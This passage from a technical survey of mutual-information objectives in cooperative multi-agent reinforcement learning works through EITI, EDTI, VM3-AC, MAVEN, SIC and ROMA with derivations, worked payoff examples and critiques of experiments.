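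$$\log \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}$$

at each step, on top of the team's reward and a curiosity bonus that shrinks with each visit to a state. The average of this log-ratio is the conditional mutual information $I(S_2'; S_1, A_1 \mid S_2, A_2)$. It is zero if nothing agent 1 does affects where agent 2 ends up.

Suppose a door opens only while someone stands on a switch, and agent 1 is on the switch 10% of the times that agent 2 steps towards the door. Agent 2 gets through with probability 1 if agent 1 is on the switch and 0.1 overall, so agent 1 receives a reward of $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits for standing there. If agent 1 were always on the switch when agent 2 stepped towards the door, both probabilities would be 1 and the reward would be zero. The reward is therefore largest while the useful behaviour is still rare.

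EITI values every interaction equally, including opening a door to an empty room. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) adds a value to each interaction. It replaces the log-ratio with

$$u_2 + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)}{p(s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2)}\right) V_2(s'),$$

where $u_2$ is agent 2's curiosity bonus and $V_2(s')$ is the reward, from curiosity and the task together, that agent 2 can expect from the next state onwards. In the door example, the bracket is 0.9, so agent 1 earns about 0.9 times the value of what lies behind the door. As the curiosity bonuses fade, only doors that lead to task reward keep paying. The bracket never exceeds EITI's log-ratio, because $1 - 1/x \leq \log x$.

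Both formulas require the two transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate them by counting visits in a table when the task is small. In one task the table held 100 million entries and took 1.6 GB per agent, while a neural network with 74,800 parameters took 0.6 MB and learned slightly more slowly. When networks estimate both the numerator and the denominator, the EITI reward is no longer an upper or lower bound on the mutual information.

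The experiments use grid worlds with episodes of 300 steps and very sparse rewards:

- **Pass** is a 30 × 30 grid with two rooms, a door and a switch on each side. The team earns 1000 only when both agents reach the second room, so the first one through has to hold the door for the other.
- **Secret-room** is a 25 × 25 grid with three doors, only one of which leads to the 1000 points.
- **Push-box** is a 15 × 15 room where a box moves only if two agents push it the same way at once. Getting it to the wall earns 1000.
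- **Island** is a 10 × 10 grid with nine treasures worth 10 each and a beast worth 300, which is too strong for one agent.

In Pass, both of Wang and colleagues' methods, EITI and EDTI, learned to get the two agents through, and did so faster than the other methods that succeeded. Social influence did not learn the task, even with a curiosity bonus added. EITI's rewards highlighted the switches and the door within 100 training updates. EDTI's took 2,100, since they depend on a value function that also has to be learned. In Secret-room, EDTI scored higher. After 7,400 updates it had narrowed its rewards to the useful door, while EITI still rewarded all three doors equally. In Push-box, the competing methods earned almost no reward. On Island, EITI and EDTI caught the beast, while other methods tended to collect treasure instead.

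The results are strong on tasks built around a few points where agents must interact. These tasks all have small, discrete state spaces, and their agents can see each other's positions, which suits methods that need to estimate how one agent's state affects another's.

### Correlating actions taken at the same time

Neither approach covers two agents that must act together on the same step. If both choose simultaneously and independently given the state, then $p(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$ and the mutual information between their actions is zero, whatever their policies are. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a method called VM3-AC, which draws a vector $z_t$ from a Gaussian distribution at every step of training and feeds it to all the policies.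 The actions can then be correlated because they can depend on the same random numbers. SIC also relies on a shared random signal.

VM3-AC then applies a form of the Barber-Agakov bound to each pair of agents:

$$I(a_i; a_j \mid s) \;\geq\; H(a_j \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a_j \mid a_i, s)\big].$$

The first term rewards varied actions, and the second rewards actions that a learned network $q$ can predict from a teammate's actions. Together, they favour teams that explore many actions in a coordinated way. The first term is an entropy that depends on the policy being trained, unlike the entropy of an agent's index, which was a known constant.

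That entropy is hard to compute because it averages the policy over every possible $z_t$. Kim and colleagues replace it with the entropy of the policy given the sampled $z_t$, and report that this works well. The result is still a valid lower bound, but a very loose one. Once $z_t$ and the state are fixed, the agents' actions are independent, so knowing $z_t$ reduces uncertainty about $a_j$ at least as much as knowing $a_i$ does. The replacement entropy therefore never exceeds $H(a_j \mid a_i, s)$, and the bound never exceeds zero. A team that ignores $z_t$ already reaches zero with a perfect predictor, so in practice this term can't reward agents for coordinating through $z_t$. The benefit of the shared input more likely comes from the correlated exploration it produces.

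The experiments are consistent with this. In a predator-prey task where catching each prey takes two agents, teams trained with VM3-AC spread out in pairs early on, while teams trained with a plain entropy bonus wandered separately. VM3-AC scored higher than social influence and MAVEN on several continuous control tasks, with the largest gains where agents must synchronize their movements. Kim and colleagues tested removing the shared input in one task, and VM3-AC's score fell.

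Agents can't share a fresh random vector at run time without communicating, so Kim and colleagues tried fixing $z_t$ at its average, zero, after training. This makes the actions independent again, given the state. The predator-prey scores barely changed. For two, three and four agents, they were 413, 734 and 1123 with random $z_t$, and 409, 743 and 1147 with $z_t$ fixed. The trained teams evidently did not need mutual information between their simultaneous actions to perform well.

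### Two conventions and one bit

A two-agent game shows why good teams may not need it. Each agent picks A or B. The team earns 10 if both pick A, 6 if both pick B, and 0 if they differ. Suppose the agents share a coin flip and play (A,A) on heads and (B,B) on tails. Each agent's action then has an entropy of 1 bit, and seeing one action removes all uncertainty about the other, so the mutual information is

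$$I(a_1; a_2) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If the agents always play (A,A), neither action is uncertain, so the mutual information is 0 bits. The better team has lower mutual information, which does not depend on the payoffs. If (B,B) lost the team 100 points, mixing evenly between (A,A) and (B,B) would still give 1 bit.

Now add an intrinsic reward of $\beta$ points per bit and leave it on. A team that plays (A,A) with probability $p$ and (B,B) otherwise receives

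$$6 + 4p + \beta H(p), \qquad \text{with its maximum at} \quad p = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-4/\beta}},$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice in bits. With $\beta = 1$ the best team under this objective plays (B,B) about 6% of the time and earns 9.76 points from the task. With $\beta = 2$ it does so 20% of the time and earns 9.2, and with $\beta = 4$, a third of the time, earning 8.67. No positive $\beta$ makes it optimal to always play (A,A), because the first small deviation from certainty always adds more information reward than it costs.

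The loss is small if $\beta$ is small, and the extra mixing is useful early in training because it can lead a team that has only found (B,B) to try something else. This is a reason to reduce the weight to zero as training goes on, or to remove the source of the correlation at run time, as Kim and colleagues did. Jaques and colleagues instead gradually raised the weight of influence over 20 to 350 million steps, which gives agents time to learn the game first but leaves the incentive to mix at full strength at the end. PMIC later provided evidence that rewarding correlation can also keep agents stuck in bad joint behavior.

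The example holds the situation fixed. If a light showed both agents whether A or B gave the higher reward, the best team would follow the light, and the agents' actions would share 1 bit of information across episodes but none for any given light. A method that conditions on the state when it measures information may therefore give the best team a score of zero. Without that conditioning, a method can reward agents for responding sensibly to the same situation, but it also rewards arbitrary mixing.

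### Using information to recognise a partner

Information can also help an agent work out who it is playing with, without any reward for influencing them. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) trains one agent to play with others whose fixed policies are drawn at random from a set. Its method, CLAM, uses a network to turn the agent's own observations so far into a vector, which the agent's policy takes as an extra input.

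CLAM trains its network on the InfoNCE matching task. It cuts two random windows from each recorded episode and blanks out some of the steps in one of them. For each window, the network then has to pick out the other window from the same episode among those in the batch. LIAM, an earlier method, needed the other agents' observations during training, which are hard to obtain if the partner is a person. Ma and colleagues report that CLAM raised scores by at least 28% in cooperative and competitive tasks.

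The matching task is only a proxy for recognising policies. It treats two episodes with the same partner as different, and the network may match two windows from one episode by something like the agents' starting positions. The loss rewards the network for picking up anything that distinguishes episodes, so the agent must learn through reinforcement learning to use the parts that concern the partner.

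Recognition matters most in zero-shot coordination, where agents have to cooperate with partners they have never trained with. This is difficult because teams that train together invent private conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one agent sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four actions. One pair may learn to signal 2 with action B, and another with action C.

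The usual remedy is to train a main agent with a varied population of partners. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, use mutual information to keep that population varied. Their method, ScaPT, puts all the partners in one network with a shared body and a small separate output module for each partner. The objective is

$$I(A; U \mid H),$$

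where $U$ is the index of the module, $A$ is its action and $H$ is what it has observed so far. It is high when different partners act differently in the same situation. Like information about an agent's identity, it has a ceiling, here 2.3 bits for five equally likely partners.

ScaPT can't raise this quantity by gradient descent, because its partners take the action with the highest estimated value, and a small change in the values usually leaves that action the same. Instead, whenever one partner takes an action, ScaPT lowers the other modules' values for that action. Hui and colleagues prove that if this lowers one other module's value for an action that module currently prefers, and nothing else changes, that sample's contribution to the mutual information can't fall. This substitute is unbounded, though, and keeps lowering values even after the partners already act differently, so its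 weight matters.

They tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see each other's cards but not their own and share what they know through a limited number of hints. Without the mutual-information term, the partners soon chose the same action almost every time, and the main agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. Giving the term a weight of 1 kept the partners distinct, but a weight of 10 made them no more varied, and they played worse with each other.

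In two-player Hanabi, ScaPT scored 15.95 with 40 agents from other training methods, compared with 7.68 for ordinary training. A rival method that raises the population's entropy scored 15.64. The standard error was about 3 for both ScaPT and the rival, so the type of diversity objective seems to matter less than having one. Population size also affected the results. In the five-player game, ScaPT's score with unfamiliar agents rose from 6.18 with two partners to 11.35 with five and 11.39 with eight, then fell to 9.10 with fifteen.

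Here, only the partners have to use inferior conventions for the sake of variety. The main agent receives no reward for being different, but it has to adapt to them. Ni and colleagues found that a single agent trained with a growing population of partners tends to settle on one compromise strategy that works moderately well with all of them. Their alternative, which has no information objective, groups the partners by how well they play together, trains a specialist for each group, and picks a specialist by inferring the new partner's intentions.

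A team with fixed partners can also benefit from prediction. In *CoLF* (Despature, Shibata and Matsubara, 2026), two four-legged robots push a box to a landmark that a person names in words. If each robot interprets the words separately, they may head for different landmarks. So only the leader receives the goal, and the follower has to keep up by watching the box and the leader. The objective is to raise the mutual information between the leader's action $a^L$ and the follower's observation $o^F$. CoLF treats the entropy of the leader's action as a constant, which leaves a prediction loss,

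$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a^L \mid o^F)\big],$$

that it adds to the follower's training with a weight of 0.03. The leader's training does not include this loss. It therefore mostly tightens the bound by improving the predictor, and does little to make the leader's actions easier to read. Its main effect is probably on the follower's network, which has to represent where the leader is heading and can use that when it chooses its own action.

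In simulation, with one landmark, the box ended within 0.65 m of the goal in 44% of trials with the prediction loss and 33% without it, a gap well within the variation between the three training runs. With two similar landmarks, the figures were 59% and 22%. Despature and colleagues also tested real robots, where CoLF succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and a standard method in which both robots interpret the instruction succeeded in 11. These two methods differ in both roles and loss, so only the simulations isolate the effect of the prediction loss.

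## A shared latent variable for joint exploration (MAVEN, 2019)

MAVEN (multi-agent variational exploration), by Mahajan and colleagues, ties the whole team's behaviour to a single random choice at the start of each episode, rather than connecting the agents' behaviour to one another as the influence methods do. It addresses a fault in QMIX, which combines the agents' utilities through a monotonic mixer, that appears even in a one-step game.

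### A payoff table that QMIX gets wrong

Two agents each pick A, B or C at the same time and share the reward. Each cell below gives the true payoff, followed in brackets by the value QMIX learned after training on all nine action pairs equally often.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10.4 (6.08) | 0 (6.08) | 10 (8.95) |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 (6.00) | 10 (5.99) | 10 (8.87) |
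| **Agent 1 plays C** | 10 (8.99) | 10 (8.99) | 10 (11.87) |

QMIX ranks (C,C) highest, so the agents earn 10 when they could earn 10.4. The payoffs are nonmonotonic, meaning that an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its teammate does. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1's best action is A and its worst is B, but if agent 2 plays B, agent 1's worst action is A. Under QMIX's monotonic mixer, each agent has only one ranking for all of its teammate's actions, and no single ranking fits both cases. QMIX learns values that keep its average squared error low, and these rank C highest because C never leads to a payoff of zero.

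A loss of 0.4 is small, but Mahajan and colleagues' first theorem shows that it can be much larger. It covers one-step games with $n$ agents and $k \geq 3$ actions each, where one joint action pays $R + \delta$, the $b$ joint actions around it pay 0, and the remaining $a$ pay a safe $R$. If the training data covers all joint actions equally, QMIX misses the best one whenever the ratio of the top payoff to the safe one is above 1 and satisfies

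$$\frac{R+\delta}{R} \leq \sqrt{\frac{(b+1)\,a}{b+a}}, \qquad a = k^n - b - 1, \qquad b = \sum_{s=1}^{k-2} \binom{n+s-1}{n-1}.$$

With two agents and three actions, $b = 2$ and $a = 9 - 3 = 6$. The square root is $\sqrt{18/8} = 1.5$, so QMIX can miss an optimum that is up to 50% higher than the safe payoff. In the table above, QMIX can miss any top payoff up to 15.

The 50% threshold comes from comparing two ways of fitting the table. One fit gets the optimum exactly right and gives the other eight cells their average, 7.5, for a total squared error of 150. The other gets the six safe cells right and averages the optimum with the two zeros, for an error of $\tfrac{2}{3}(10+\delta)^2$. The second fit has the lower error until $\delta$ reaches 5, which is 50% of the safe payoff of 10. The threshold rises with the size of the game, and the same formula gives 100% for two agents with four actions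 and 118% for four agents with three. The formula guarantees a miss for $\delta$ up to the threshold but does not guarantee success above it.

### Why more random exploration can hurt

The second theorem covers epsilon-greedy exploration, under which QMIX doesn't normally visit all joint actions equally. It gives a lower bound on the probability that QMIX ends up with the worse policy, and this bound rises with the exploration rate $\epsilon$. One reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper first thought the analysis restated a known weakness of epsilon-greedy, but raised the paper's score after the reply, partly because of this theorem.

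For example, suppose we change the reward for (A,A) in the table to 12, and the agents already favour that cell. Training weights each cell by how often the agents visit it.

- **With $\epsilon = 0.05$**, the best monotonic fit that ranks A first for both agents has a weighted squared error of 0.08. Every other ranking costs about 0.12 or more, so the team stays at (A,A).
- **With $\epsilon = 0.3$**, ranking A first costs 2.53, while ranking C first costs only 1.48. The fit therefore moves the team to (C,C).

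More randomness makes it more likely that one agent plays A while the other plays B, and the resulting zero rewards lower the estimate for A. At (C,C), an agent that deviates alone still earns 10, so the team has no incentive to return to A.

Committed exploration can help because a team that keeps to one joint behaviour mostly collects data about that behaviour and can learn its value. The payoff of 12 in this example is in the range that QMIX must miss under uniform data, but a team that commits to (A,A) and rarely deviates can keep it.

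Another remedy, *Weighted QMIX* (2020), changes the loss instead of exploration. It gives each joint action a weight between 0 and 1, so that errors on the best joint action count for more than errors on the others. Amato notes that some weighting always lets the agents' separate choices recover the optimal policy. To estimate which joint action is best, the algorithm trains a second, unrestricted value network. The method also bears on a question from another of MAVEN's reviewers, whether QMIX fails because of its exploration or because of what it can represent. Both contribute. QMIX can represent the best policy here, since it only has to rank A first for each agent, but it can't represent the whole table, which it is trained to fit when the data is widely spread.

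### One choice of $z$ per episode

MAVEN lets the team hold several joint behaviours at once and commit to one of them for each episode. It works as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, a small network called the hierarchical policy reads the initial state $s_0$ and a random number, and picks a value of the latent variable $z$. In the ablations, $z$ has 16 possible values.
2. Each agent processes its own observations with a recurrent network, as in QMIX. A second network takes $z$ and the agent's index and outputs the weights of the recurrent network's last layer. The same observations can therefore lead to different utilities under different values of $z$.
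3. The agents act on these utilities until the episode ends, with $z$ fixed throughout. They still take occasional epsilon-greedy random actions.

In the four-room maze, one value of $z$ could make an agent follow the long path for all twelve steps, a sequence that separate random moves almost never produce.

With these steps alone, Q-learning could train the agents to ignore $z$, and all 16 values would then produce the same behaviour. To prevent this, MAVEN maximises the mutual information between $z$ and the team's trajectory $\tau$.

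Like ScaPT's partners, the agents take the action with the highest utility, which gives no useful gradient. MAVEN therefore encodes the trajectory through a Boltzmann policy for each agent,

$$\sigma(a_i) = \frac{e^{Q_i(\tau_i, a_i; z)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_i(\tau_i, a'; z)}},$$

written here without a temperature. If two actions have utilities of 1.0 and 1.2, their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. Raising the lower utility to 1.1 doesn't change the greedy choice, but it moves the probabilities to 0.475 and 0.525. A classifier $q_\upsilon$ then guesses $z$ from the encoded trajectory $\sigma(\tau)$, and the Barber-Agakov bound gives

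$$I(z; \sigma(\tau)) \;\geq\; J_V = H(z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\upsilon(z \mid \sigma(\tau))\big].$$

MAVEN uses the same mutual-information bound as DIAYN, and one reviewer privately summarized the method as "MAVEN=QMIX+DIAYN". However, DIAYN uses the bound as a reward, while MAVEN increases it by direct gradient ascent. The gradient passes from the classifier through the Boltzmann probabilities to the utilities.

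MAVEN's Q-learning target contains only the task's reward, so the agents don't have to estimate the value of a shifting bonus. But the gradient of its mutual-information objective can't pass through the environment. The gradient can make the agents act more distinctively in the states they already visit, but unlike DIAYN's reward, it can't train them to take an ordinary-looking action now to get somewhere distinctive later.

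### The full objective

MAVEN combines three terms:

$$\max_{\upsilon, \phi, \eta, \psi, \theta} \; J_{RL}(\theta) + \lambda_{MI}\, J_V(\upsilon, \phi, \eta, \psi) - \lambda_{QL}\, L_{QL}(\phi, \eta, \psi).$$

| Term | What it measures | Parameters it updates |
|---|---|---|
| $J_{RL}$ | The task reward the team collects in an episode | $\theta$, the hierarchical policy that picks $z$ |
| $J_V$ | How well the classifier can infer $z$ from the team's behaviour | $\upsilon$, the classifier, together with the value networks $\phi$, $\eta$ and $\psi$ |
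| $L_{QL}$ | QMIX's Q-learning error, with $z$ held fixed | $\eta$, the agents' recurrent network; $\phi$, the network that turns $z$ into weights; $\psi$, the mixer |

The Boltzmann policies use the unmixed utilities, so $J_V$ acts mostly on $\phi$ and $\eta$. *QVMix and QVMix-Max* (Leroy, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), which used MAVEN as a baseline, says that training alternates between updating the value networks with the hierarchical policy frozen and updating the hierarchical policy with the value networks frozen. The hierarchical policy is trained by a policy-gradient method on each episode's total reward.

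In the game where (A,A) gives a task reward of 10 and (B,B) gives 6, an added reward for correlated actions always encourages the team to play (B,B) some of the time. MAVEN avoids this problem because $J_V$ does not update $\theta$. MAVEN can assign each convention its own value of $z$, and the hierarchical policy then learns from task reward alone to choose the value that leads to (A,A). $J_V$ still changes the utilities for whichever $z$ the team ends up using, so $\lambda_{MI}$ has to be small enough not to distort them.

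### Experiments on matrix games and StarCraft

Mahajan and colleagues first tested MAVEN on a ten-step matrix game for two agents. The first step has nonmonotonic payoffs and leads into one of two branches. Any joint action that pays zero ends the game, and the branches differ in value only at their last states. Over 20 random runs, QMIX settled on a policy with a total payoff of 10, while MAVEN learned the best policy, which earns 13. Mahajan and colleagues designed the game to combine both of QMIX's difficulties, so the result shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how often real tasks have this structure.

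In the original submission's StarCraft experiments, MAVEN learned faster than QMIX on the map `3s5z` but reached the same final win rate, and QMIX finished ahead on `10m_vs_11m`. The meta-review described the original experiments as too weak but credited the reply to reviewers with much better results. In those results, MAVEN clearly beat QMIX and the other baselines on two super hard maps, `corridor` and `6h_vs_8z`. On easy and hard maps, it did about as well as QMIX.

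MAVEN's larger advantage on harder maps is consistent with exploration being the bottleneck. However, Hu and colleagues' slower epsilon schedule also helped QMIX a lot on `6h_vs_8z`, so a poorly tuned baseline could explain at least part of MAVEN's lead there.

SMAC was not built to test exploration, so Mahajan and colleagues made new maps. On one map, two marines can reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one, and the short corridor closes after 5 million training steps. QMIX's win rate did not recover after the closure, but MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor, presumably because some value of $z$ already led there. On another map, two marines move through a branching cave and earn extra reward only if they take the right sequence of turns. MAVEN earned the highest average reward at both cave depths tested.

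The corridor result is the clearest evidence that keeping several behaviours available is useful, but it doesn't show that QMIX failed because of its monotonic mixer. Under a typical schedule, $\epsilon$ reaches its minimum long before 5 million steps, and any method that has stopped exploring would struggle when its only known route closes.

### Which parts matter

The ablations, on the corridor map with 16 values of $z$, test the learned hierarchical policy and the mutual-information term. Replacing the learned policy with a uniform random choice of $z$ made MAVEN significantly worse, and removing the mutual-information term as well made it worse still. Restoring the learned policy but not the mutual-information term recovered some of the performance. With neither part, the method resembles bootstrapped DQN, a single-agent method that trains several value functions from different random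 starting weights and follows one of them for each episode, because only the initial weights keep the behaviours apart.

The information term and the learned policy for choosing $z$ therefore both seem to help. The information term keeps the 16 values of $z$ from all producing the same behavior, and the learned policy spends most training episodes on promising values. If $z$ were chosen uniformly, on average fifteen of every sixteen episodes would go to values other than the best.

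The mutual-information term may still not produce useful variety in the team's behavior. Like information about an agent's identity, it has a maximum, here 4 bits for 16 equally likely latent values, and the team can reach it through trivial differences. Any further useful variety has to come from Q-learning and from the different data the team collects under each latent value.

### A shared signal that no policy chooses

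Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SIC, a method similar to MAVEN that also draws a signal at the start of each episode and gives it to every agent. The signal is a vector sampled from a fixed normal distribution, so it carries no information about the state and no learned policy selects it. SIC adds to existing policy-gradient methods a loss that rewards the team when a central network can reconstruct the signal from the state and the agents' behaviour.

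The argument for SIC uses the example of two cars, A and B, at a junction. Ideally, A goes while B stops half the time, and B goes while A stops the other half. They can't achieve this by randomising independently. For example, if each goes with probability ½, both will go a quarter of the time. They can achieve it exactly if both see the same signal, such as a traffic policeman's pose.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a team can reproduce any joint policy of a central controller if each agent responds to each signal with one definite action. The proof assigns each joint action a share of the signals equal to its probability. It assumes that every agent sees the state. If the agents see different parts of it, a central controller can combine their observations, and a random signal independent of the state can't replace that.

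A larger set of policies also doesn't guarantee a higher reward. In a one-step cooperative game, some single joint action is always at least as good as any mixture. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proves for Dec-POMDPs that, given enough extra memory, agents without a shared source of randomness can do at least as well as any team that has one. In its example, two agents can't tell which of two states they are in. If they choose independently at random, they lose $R/2$ per step on average, and if they share a coin flip, they average zero. If each agent can instead remember one bit, they can alternate between two joint actions and gain $R$ on every step.

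Shared randomness is more clearly useful when the opponent mustn't be able to predict the team's next move. Chen and colleagues test this in a variant of rock-paper-scissors where two teammates each choose one of two actions, and the pair of actions determines the team's move. Three of the four pairs correspond to rock, paper and scissors, and the fourth is a bad move. The best strategy is to play each good move a third of the time, which independent agents can't do without sometimes playing the bad one. With SIC, the team divided the space of signals into three regions of roughly equal probability, one for each good move.

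The gains in a predator-prey game were smaller. Chen and colleagues added SIC to MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent learns from a centralised value function, and compared the predators over ten seeds. The scores below are against MADDPG prey.

| Predators | Two against two | Four against four |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 41.3 ± 3.9 |
| MADDPG with SIC | 3.32 ± 0.47 | 42.2 ± 4.7 |
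| MADDPG with SIC, no information loss | 3.14 ± 0.56 | 39.6 ± 6.6 |

SIC's predators scored highest in both settings, but the differences are well within the spread between runs. The version without the information loss scored lower than the full method in both settings, which is consistent with agents learning to ignore a signal when nothing rewards them for using it. In a separate test of 10,000 games from one fixed starting position, SIC's predators made 3,806 catches and MADDPG's made 3,068.

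SIC's lower bound can also be loose because its signal is continuous. With a discrete $z$, such as MAVEN's 16 values, the classifier can output any distribution over the values, so the bound can in principle become exact. With a continuous signal, the classifier has to assume a shape for the distribution, and SIC's squared-error loss amounts to assuming a bell curve of fixed width. If a team splits a two-dimensional signal into three equal wedges and plays one move for each, the move reveals which wedge the signal came from, which is 1.58 bits. A bell curve of unit width around the middle of the wedge gives a bound of only about 0.77 bits, because it fits the wedge poorly. The loss still pushes the agents to use the signal, but its value is a poor measure of how much they use it.

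### Does a shared $z$ break decentralised execution?

In *PMIC*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) object that MAVEN and SIC both violate centralised training with decentralised execution. The agents need the shared variable while they act, so the methods would fail in deployments where the agents can't communicate globally.

This objection is weak for SIC. Its signal doesn't depend on anything that happens in the episode, so the agents can store the same random seed before deployment and each compute the signal alone. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) treats a shared seed as common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. It shows that agents can carry out joint policies without communicating if those policies depend only on common knowledge. Amato sees a grey area in whether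 training counts as centralised when methods agree on random seeds, but their execution is decentralised either way.

MAVEN is harder to defend as decentralised, because its hierarchical policy takes the initial state $s_0$ as input. If every episode starts the same way, as in the ten-step matrix game, each agent knows $s_0$ and can work out $z$ from the shared seed. But suppose that food in the four-room maze starts in only two rooms, which change between episodes. The best $z$ then depends on which rooms have food, and no agent can see all the rooms from the centre, so something with a view of the whole maze has to choose $z$ and send it to the agents.

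The agents need to share only one of 16 values, or 4 bits, once per episode. This is far less communication than in methods that exchange messages at every step, and a team that can talk before the episode starts could manage it. A team that never has a shared view of the starting situation could not, and Li and colleagues are right about such teams.

Such a team could still train with MAVEN and then fix $z$ at the value with the highest average reward, which makes execution fully decentralised. How much this would reduce reward depends on how much the choice of $z$ relies on $s_0$. On `3s5z`, Mahajan and colleagues found that the hierarchical policy came to assign the same $z$ to similar initial states, so it evidently uses $s_0$ to some extent. Their ablations compare the learned policy only with a uniform one. Comparing it with a learned policy that can't see $s_0$ would test this more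 directly.

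## Roles inferred from each agent's observations (ROMA, 2020)

MAVEN's latent variable belongs to the whole team, so something has to choose it and make sure that every agent knows it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, instead give each agent its own latent variable, a role, which the agent computes from what it currently observes. The agents don't need to communicate, so execution stays fully decentralised. (Tonghan Wang, the first author, also led the work on EITI and EDTI.)

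ROMA also differs from MAVEN in its goal, which is to divide labour among agents rather than to improve exploration. Wang and colleagues take Adam Smith's pin factory as their model, where making one pin involves up to eighteen tasks. A single shared policy would struggle to learn them all, but separate networks waste experience because agents often do similar work. ROMA is meant to let agents with similar roles share what they learn while agents with different roles specialise.

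### From an observation to a policy

Each agent goes through the same steps at every moment of an episode.

1. A small network, the role encoder, reads the agent's observation $o_i$ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution in three dimensions. The agent draws its role $\rho_i$ from that distribution.
2. A second network, the role decoder, takes the role and outputs the weights of the last layer of the agent's utility network. It is a hyper-network, a network whose output is another network's weights. MAVEN does the same with $z$ and the agent's index.
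3. The rest of the utility network, including a recurrent layer that summarises the agent's past, is the same for all agents and roles. It ends in one utility per action.
4. During training, QMIX's mixer combines the utilities into a team value.

The role changes how the utility network uses its input. It adds no information about the task, because the network already receives the observation from which the role is inferred. The same memory of past events can produce different utilities under different roles. Two agents with nearby roles get similar weights, so one agent's experience also trains the other.

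Wang and colleagues want roles to be dynamic, identifiable and specialised. Roles are dynamic by construction, since the agent recomputes its role from each new observation. Identifiable means that an agent's behaviour over time reveals its role, and specialised means that agents with similar roles work on similar sub-tasks. Each of these two properties has its own loss, which ROMA adds to QMIX's Q-learning error:

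$$L = L_{TD} + \lambda_I L_I + \lambda_D L_D.$$

A grid search gave $\lambda_I = 10^{-4}$ for identifiability and $\lambda_D = 10^{-2}$ for specialisation, and all the experiments use these values.

### Deriving the identifiability loss

A role that depends only on the current observation can change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes learning unstable. ROMA therefore ties the role to the agent's longer-term behaviour by maximising $I(\rho_i^t; \tau_i^{t-1} \mid o_i^t)$, the mutual information between the agent's current role and its trajectory up to the previous step, given its current observation.

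The derivation is the Barber-Agakov bound with everything conditioned on the observation. A learned network $q$, the trajectory encoder, predicts the role from the agent's history. Dropping the agent's index, the information splits into two parts:

$$I(\rho^t; \tau^{t-1} \mid o^t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t)}{p(\rho^t \mid o^t)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t) \,\|\, q(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t)\big)\Big].$$

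The first term is the lower bound. The denominator $p(\rho^t \mid o^t)$ is the role encoder's own Gaussian, which the algorithm knows exactly. Since the agent draws its role from that Gaussian, averaging over roles turns the first term into a negative KL divergence, and maximising it means minimising

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\rho^t \mid o^t) \,\|\, q(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t)\big)\Big].$$

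In the slides for their conference talk, Wang and colleagues write the same loss as a cross-entropy minus an entropy.

### The information is always zero

The last step of this derivation depends on a fact that undermines the objective. The role encoder reads only the current observation, so once that observation is known, the past says nothing more about the role. Wang and colleagues state this independence themselves in their appendix and use it to simplify the bound. But it means that $p(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t) = p(\rho^t \mid o^t)$, and therefore

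$$I(\rho^t; \tau^{t-1} \mid o^t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}, o^t)}{p(\rho^t \mid o^t)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\log 1] = 0.$$

The mutual information is zero for any network weights. Since $-L_I$ is never above zero, it is a valid lower bound. Lowering $L_I$ brings this bound closer to the true value without making roles any more identifiable, as the objective defines it.

The loss can still influence the roles, but how much depends on the trajectory encoder's inputs. In the formula, these are the current observation and the history. The trajectory encoder could therefore learn to copy the role encoder, which would bring the loss to zero whatever the roles were. The loss would then affect the roles only while the trajectory encoder was still learning to match the role encoder, by discouraging the role encoder from changing quickly.

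The implementation details in the same appendix describe a narrower input, the hidden state of the recurrent layer "after the last time step". If this is the step before the current one, as the notation $\tau^{t-1}$ suggests, the trajectory encoder has to predict the role without the newest observation. The loss then splits differently:

$$L_I = I(\rho^t; o^t \mid \tau^{t-1}) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1}) \,\|\, q(\rho^t \mid \tau^{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

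The first term is the information the newest observation gives about the role when the past is already known. Under this reading, minimising the loss lowers a mutual information, so roles become easier to predict from one step to the next. An agent in the four-room maze that turns a corner and sees food would be penalised for switching to a very different role, unless its path so far made the switch predictable.

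For instance, suppose the encoder's mean is 0.5 away from the predicted mean in one dimension and both variances are 0.1. The penalty is $0.5^2/(2 \times 0.1) = 1.25$ nats. With both variances at 1, it falls to 0.125. The loss can also fall, then, because the role distributions become wider, and it reaches zero if every agent always has the same role distribution. Smooth roles are useful only if something else makes them differ, which is a good reason for the small weight $\lambda_I$.

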